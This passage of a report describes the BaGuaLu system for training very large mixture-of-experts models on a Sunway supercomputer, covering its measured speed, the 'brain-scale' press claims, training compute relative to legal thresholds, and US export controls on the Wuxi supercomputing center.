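The gate can also cause delays. If it sends many tokens to a few experts, the nodes with those experts fall behind and all the others wait. A method called SWIPE evens out the load by moving tokens from overfull experts to experts with room. Some tokens therefore go to an expert that the gate did not rank first, which may reduce accuracy.

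Under plain data parallelism, every node with a copy of some parameters also stores the same running averages and computes the same update. ParO, the system's optimizer, reduces this duplication by having each node update one part of the parameters and pass the result to the others, which saves memory and time. It helps most with parameters that many nodes share, such as those of the attention layers.

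BaGuaLu also sets the precision separately for each type of layer, using FP16 where it works and FP32 elsewhere. FP16 is faster on this chip, but it covers a narrow range of values, so very small gradients can round to zero.

### Speed

The team measured three model sizes. The 96,000 nodes have a combined FP16 peak of 5.3 exaflops:

| Parameters | Speed in mixed precision | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
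| 1.93 trillion | 1.18 exaflops | 22% |
| 14.5 trillion | 1.002 exaflops | 19% |
| 174 trillion | 0.23 exaflops | 4% |

The 5.3 exaflops is a theoretical peak, while the 4.4 exaflops that the quantum simulation reached on the same machine was a sustained speed on a program that suited the hardware unusually well. Tom's Hardware mistook the 5.3 figure for a new claim about actual performance and concluded from the discrepancy that the published figures were unreliable.

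The first two results are respectable for a chip with such slow memory. The drop to 4% for the largest model probably has two main causes, communication and memory traffic. With 96,000 experts in a layer, nearly every token on a node has to go to a different node, often over the slower links, so the network carries many tiny messages. The chip must also do about 360 operations on each number it fetches from memory to reach its FP16 peak, but each parameter takes part in only two operations per token. An expert therefore needs at least 180 tokens at a time to keep the chip busy, which adds up to more than 17 million tokens per training step across all 96,000 experts. With fewer tokens, the compute cores wait for memory.

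### The "brain-scale" headlines

In June 2022 the South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model* reported that the team had used the machine to train a model with 174 trillion parameters, and called the model as sophisticated as a human brain. The paper itself claims only that BaGuaLu "has the capability to train" a model of this size. The Decoder's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the team had trained the 1.93-trillion-parameter model and had shown only that the larger ones were possible.

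The paper's only full loss curve, which tracks the model's prediction error during training, covers 500 steps of the 1.93-trillion-parameter model on half the machine. This is enough to show that the software works and that the model was learning, but training a useful language model takes many thousands of steps. The paper reports no test of what any of the three models could do. Tang said in his interview that his team had not trained the 100-trillion-parameter model until it converged, and "just proved that we have the ability to do that."

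A shortage of data would have been a serious obstacle to going further. Tang's WuDao project, which built large language models at the Beijing Academy, had about 2.9 terabytes of cleaned Chinese and English text, probably less than a trillion tokens. If the gate spread a trillion tokens evenly over 96,000 experts, each expert would receive about 10 million, far too few to train its 604 million parameters well.

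There is better evidence that a Sunway machine trained a model people went on to use, though it is thin because it rests on Tang's word in one podcast interview. WuDao 2.0, announced in 2021, is a sparse model with 1.75 trillion parameters. When the host asked whether the team was training it on the Sunway supercomputer, Tang said yes and added that models of up to 100 billion parameters ran on ordinary hardware. He also said that partner companies copied the models onto hard disks because hosting them online was too expensive.

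The comparison with the brain is based on the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Estimates for the human brain range from about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which includes 174 trillion. But a parameter is a single number in a matrix, while a synapse is a living structure that changes with use and whose effect depends on timing and chemistry. The count also doesn't measure ability, which depends on training, so a network with 174 trillion random parameters would match the brain equally well.

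Two years before the BaGuaLu paper came out, Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on the site Metaculus, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* The question resolved as "yes" on 28 March 2022, eight days before the BaGuaLu talk, which suggests that the paper settled it. If so, Metaculus counted a demonstration as training. In January 2023 the site opened a narrower question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023). A dense model uses all its parameters for every input, so a mixture of experts like BaGuaLu would not qualify. Forecasters put the probability at 28% at one point and at 15% by late 2025.

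Developers did not go on to build models as large as BaGuaLu's. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that sparse models with close to a trillion parameters, about half the size of BaGuaLu's smallest test model, had become dominant among the most capable language models by 2025. Huawei trained its own sparse model on its Ascend AI chips.

### How long a large training run would take

For compute governance, the parameter count matters less than the number of operations the machine could perform in training a model. Legal thresholds for the total operations in a training run give a sense of scale. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26.

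At 1.18 exaflops, BaGuaLu's best speed, the newer Sunway machine does about 1.02 × 10^23 operations a day. It would take 98 days to reach 10^25 operations and 2.7 years to reach 10^26. These figures are optimistic because they assume that one model is trained on all 96,000 nodes, no node fails, and the speed measured in short tests holds for months. They also assume that the model runs as efficiently as the 1.93-trillion-parameter version. At the speed of the 174-trillion-parameter model, reaching the same totals would take 1.4 and 13.8 years.

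This was a great deal of computing power in 2021. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) names Summit as the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, and the paper's figures imply a 16-bit peak below 4 exaflops for Summit. The newer Sunway machine had a higher theoretical peak, although it used general-purpose processors and no graphics chips.

Companies then built much faster systems. The leading system in March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 Nvidia chips and a 16-bit peak of 200 exaflops, about 38 times the Sunway machine's. If it also sustained 22% of its peak, Colossus would reach 10^25 operations in 2.6 days and 10^26 in 26 days. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems was growing 2.5-fold a year. If that rate has held, the largest system at the end of 2026 has a peak of nearly 1,000 exaflops, nearly 190 times the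 Sunway machine's.

Actual training runs have grown as well. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, its 2025 model, as cited in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*. At BaGuaLu's best speed, the newer Sunway machine would need more than 13 years to perform that many operations.

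## US export controls on the Wuxi center and their effects

The Wuxi center had been on the US Entity List for a year when the BaGuaLu team presented its paper in April 2022. The United States restricted sales to China's supercomputer builders in four main steps, in 2015, 2019, 2021 and 2022, and the center's listing was the third.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the Entity List. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on it. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that an organization has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests. A majority can add an organization, but removal takes a unanimous vote. The Bureau publishes a short statement of reasons and little of the evidence, so outsiders can't check most of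 what it alleges about military use.

A listing restricts trade but does not ban it completely. Each entry specifies how officials will treat license applications. The policy may be case-by-case review, which leaves the outcome open, or a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to.

### The Tianhe machines, 2015

The US first restricted exports to the Sunway line's Chinese rival. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) covers the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which built the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, and the supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had used American processors and boards in both machines, and US officials believed that China used the machines for "nuclear explosive activities". The notice required case-by-case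 review of export licenses for these four institutions, a milder policy than the presumption of denial it imposed on seven alleged supporters of a terrorist network.

The notice does not mention Intel. Two months later, the trade press linked the notice to an anonymous report that Washington had banned sales of Intel's Xeon processors to the same centers (*Four Chinese Supercomputing Orgs Named* (2015)). Intel then confirmed that the Commerce Department had told it in August 2014 that supplying certain Chinese supercomputer projects required a license, and that the department had refused to grant one. The restriction on Intel's chips therefore began before the listing. NUDT had wanted newer Intel chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, but it finished the upgrade with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. By June 2018 the machine ran HPL at 61.4 petaflops, up from 33.9.

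### Sugon and the Jiangnan Institute, 2019

In June 2019 the United States added the computer maker Sugon, three chip companies in which Sugon had direct or indirect stakes, and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi to its Entity List. Export license applications for all five faced a presumption of denial. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), the Chinese military's 56th Research Institute owns the Jiangnan Institute, whose mission is to support military modernization. Sugon had publicly acknowledged having military customers.

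The Bureau also named Sugon, the Jiangnan Institute and NUDT as the three organizations leading China's exascale work. Sugon and NUDT had their own machines, so US officials evidently regarded the Jiangnan Institute as the leader of the Sunway effort. The Bureau's statement is more direct evidence of the institute's role than the cooling contract or Dongarra's slides.

The same notice contains evidence that an organization can keep buying goods after it is listed. Since 2015 NUDT had bought goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the list. The Bureau added the alias and the addresses four years after the original entry.

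### The Wuxi listing, April 2021

The Wuxi center went on the list on 8 April 2021 with six other organizations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) does not describe what each one does, but their roles are known from elsewhere:

| Organization | Role |
|---|---|
| National Supercomputing Center Wuxi | Runs TaihuLight |
| National Supercomputing Center Jinan | Home of the older Sunway BlueLight |
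| National Supercomputing Center Shenzhen | Later the home of LineShine |
| National Supercomputer Center Zhengzhou | Supercomputing center in Henan province |
| Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center | Designed TaihuLight's processor |
| Sunway Microelectronics | Sunway chip company in Chengdu |
| Tianjin Phytium Information Technology | Chip designer |

The Bureau's stated reason for all seven was that they had obtained American goods for activities that supported China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its programs for weapons of mass destruction. Because of the "and/or", nobody outside the government can tell which allegation applies to Wuxi. The center's published work is mostly civilian, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a computer that simulates the atmosphere can also simulate a weapon.

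The next day, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of using national security as a pretext to hold back Chinese technology, and promised to protect the organizations' interests.

From 8 April 2021, any American company that had sold the center a storage system needed a license to ship even a replacement disk, and it could expect a refusal. None of the usual license exceptions applied. Selling through a distributor did not avoid the requirement, which also covers sales in which a listed organization is only the end user. The company could still deliver a disk that was already on its way that day. Published research and open-source software generally fall outside the regulations, so the center's scientists could keep using programs such as the Community Atmosphere Model.

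### Goods made outside the United States

The 2021 listing left a large gap. Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere make many computer parts with American software or machinery, and US law did not automatically cover those parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which the agency released on 7 October 2022, closed much of this gap with an expanded foreign direct product rule. A direct product is something a manufacturer makes directly with a given technology or piece of software. For the organizations that the rule covers, a foreign-made item needs a US license if it passes two tests:

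1. The item is the direct product of certain American technology or software for electronics, computing or telecommunications, or it comes from a factory whose major equipment is such a product.
2. The supplier knows that a covered organization is a party to the sale, or that the item will go into something such an organization makes, buys or orders, or will help to develop or produce it.

The rule covers 28 Chinese organizations marked with "footnote 4" on the Entity List. They include the Wuxi center, the Shanghai design center, Sunway Microelectronics and the Jiangnan Institute. License applications for exports to the Wuxi center face a presumption of denial. Neither NRCPC, which built TaihuLight, nor Tsinghua is among the 28 under its own name.

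A South Korean company that makes memory chips with American machines therefore can't send them to the Wuxi center without a US license. Formally, the rule also covers sales inside China. If a Chinese foundry used American equipment to make a processor for the Shanghai design center, it would need a US license to deliver the chips. American officials could hardly inspect such a factory, but they could block its supply of new machines and spare parts.

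### What counts as a supercomputer

The October 2022 rule also restricts chips and computer parts for any supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. It defines a supercomputer as a system with peak performance of at least 100 petaflops in FP64, or 200 petaflops in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume equals 400 racks of 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, which would cover 6,400 square feet of floor.

TaihuLight's peak is 125.4 petaflops at either precision, so it meets the FP64 threshold but not the FP32 one. The space limit is unlikely to exclude it, because 32 of its 40 cabinets provide 100 petaflops and would fit unless each took up more than 1,300 cubic feet, about the size of a small room. The newer Sunway machine has about 15 times the required speed. Commercial AI clusters can also qualify, since roughly 5,100 of Nvidia's A100 chips reach 100 petaflops in FP64.

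The control covers operation, maintenance and repair, and again allows no license exceptions. TaihuLight would remain subject to it even if the Wuxi center were removed from the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only five more license applications a year under this part of the rule, compared with 1,600 for its new controls on advanced chips.

Those chip controls targeted a different kind of hardware from Wuxi's. They applied to chips that exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more and score at least 4,800, where the score is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. The A100 scores 4,992 and the SW26010-Pro about 900, so an American chip with the SW26010-Pro's arithmetic speed would have been far below the limit.

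For the Sunway line, the restrictions on chipmaking matter more. The 2022 rule requires a license for any US-controlled item that will help a Chinese factory make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below. According to an unconfirmed report in The Next Platform, the SW26010-Pro is made at exactly 14 nanometers. A more advanced successor would have to be made either in a Chinese factory with restricted access to equipment or in a foreign factory that is not allowed to serve the listed designers.

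### Changes since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the 2022 measures. Among other changes, it stopped using data transfer speed to decide which chips were controlled. Nvidia had avoided the earlier controls by selling versions with slower links in China. The change mattered little to the Wuxi center, because exporters already needed a license to send it nearly anything.

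A rule on affiliates could matter more, but it is not in force. In September 2025 the Bureau extended the controls to companies at least 50% owned by listed organizations. Until then officials had to name each affiliate separately, as they did with Sugon's three chip companies in 2019. After trade talks with China, the United States suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 (Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025)). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, it will cover any company at least 50% owned by the Wuxi center, but it will not cover Tsinghua or NRCPC merely because they work with the center.

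*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not an export. Chinese customers could therefore rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. The newest measure, a rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires a license for advanced chips that will go into a data center providing large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million on the scale that multiplies speed by bit length, or about 2,400 A100 chips. The newer Sunway machine scores around 97 million, about eight times the threshold.

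Under the same rule, chip factories have fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip is outside the controls, unless the customer is an approved or authorized designer. This should make it harder for a listed organization to order chips through an unknown company, the kind of evasion that NUDT's alias had made possible.

### TaihuLight and the 2015 ban

The dates don't fit the popular account that the 2015 ban backfired by pushing China to build TaihuLight. NRCPC had put Chinese processors into BlueLight by 2011. TaihuLight became public 16 months after the February 2015 listing and 22 months after the notice to Intel, too soon for engineers to have designed a processor from scratch, manufactured more than 40,000 of them and installed the machine. The ban also applied to the Tianhe organizations, not the Sunway ones. Feldman doubted the connection in 2016.

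Tianhe-2 is a much better example of export controls spurring Chinese chip development. NUDT had planned to buy chips from Intel, but lost access to them and installed its own accelerator in the machine about three years later. The demand for "self-controllable" technology in China's exascale program also suggests that controls encouraged domestic development. The ban may also have made later Sunway machines easier to fund, though no public budget records show this.

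### Whether the listing slowed the center

In the year after the April 2021 listing, scientists using the newer Sunway machine won a Gordon Bell Prize and presented BaGuaLu. According to The Next Platform, the machine had already run the HPL benchmark in March 2021. The papers are therefore evidence that scientists could keep using a computer they already had, but provide little evidence about whether the center could replace it.

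No successor is publicly known. The controls, secrecy or the program's normal schedule could equally explain this. The three large Sunway machines came about five years apart, so the next one would only be due about now.

The 2021 rule that listed the Wuxi center also listed Shenzhen's. Sugon's machine, which relied on an AMD design, was due in Shenzhen in 2022 but never appeared on the TOP500. The all-Chinese LineShine appeared there in 2026. If the Sugon machine never arrived, the controls may have delayed Shenzhen by about four years, and the delayed project was the one that depended on American technology. The controls did not prevent a listed center from getting the world's fastest computer on HPL.

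The controls probably hurt AI work more than simulation. About 19,000 A100 chips would have matched the newer Sunway machine's peak speed in FP16. Chinese buyers not on the Entity List could order these chips until the autumn of 2022, but the Wuxi center could not legally do so after April 2021. It may not have wanted them anyway, given its long commitment to Chinese processors.

### What outsiders can see

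The claim that controls reduced openness has better support, although the evidence is circumstantial. China's retreat from the TOP500 began in 2019, during its trade dispute with the United States. Secrecy had a clear benefit once published specifications could help American officials choose their next target. But Chinese officials may have had other motives. LineShine's appearance while the controls were still in force is also evidence that the controls did not make secrecy inevitable.

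A loss of openness also weakens the controls. In 2015 the Bureau could identify which American parts were in the Tianhe machines, but outsiders still disagree about which city the newer Sunway machine is in.

### Wuxi in the compute governance literature

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, is the main statement of the theory. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips. They focus on that commercial supply chain, and the Wuxi center is not one of their main examples. The center is also not central to the work of Pilz and colleagues, who measure trends across hundreds of AI supercomputers.

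It has been possible to quantify Wuxi's computing power by multiplying the number of nodes given in a scientific paper by the speed of the chip. Detection has worked less well, as the uncertainty about the newer machine's location shows. The United States can exclude the center from computing power only indirectly. It doesn't supply the center's processors, so it can't withhold them, but it can restrict the machines used to make them, where the concentrated supply chain gives it real influence.

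### The case for the controls and the case against

Supporters have two arguments for the controls even if Chinese supercomputing continued. The first is that American companies should not contribute to a weapons program. In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that computing facilities of the kind found at the listed organizations helped to design hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. If that is true of Wuxi, even a small American contribution is hard to defend. The second argument is that a delay of a few years matters a great deal when the leading systems grow so fast. By March 2025, the leading American AI supercomputer had 38 times the peak performance of the newer Sunway machine. Most of this gap comes from American investment, and the controls account for an unknown part of it.

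Critics reply that the controls give Chinese buyers a reason to choose Chinese chips even when foreign ones are better, which gives domestic designers customers and experience. The case of Tianhe-2 supports this argument, and LineShine may too. Critics can also point to the harm to civilian science, since the same restrictions apply to a disk for climate data and a disk for weapons research. How much weight this objection deserves depends on what the center does for the military, which the Bureau has not published.

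DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extended suspension of the affiliates rule to the trade truce between the two governments. China has likewise extended its suspension of a ban on selling goods with military uses to 16 American organizations for another two months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). A control that officials justify by national security and then suspend in a trade deal is harder to present as a fixed safety limit. It is also hard to plan around, because a supplier to a company half owned by a listed center can't yet know whether it will need a license on 11 January 2027.
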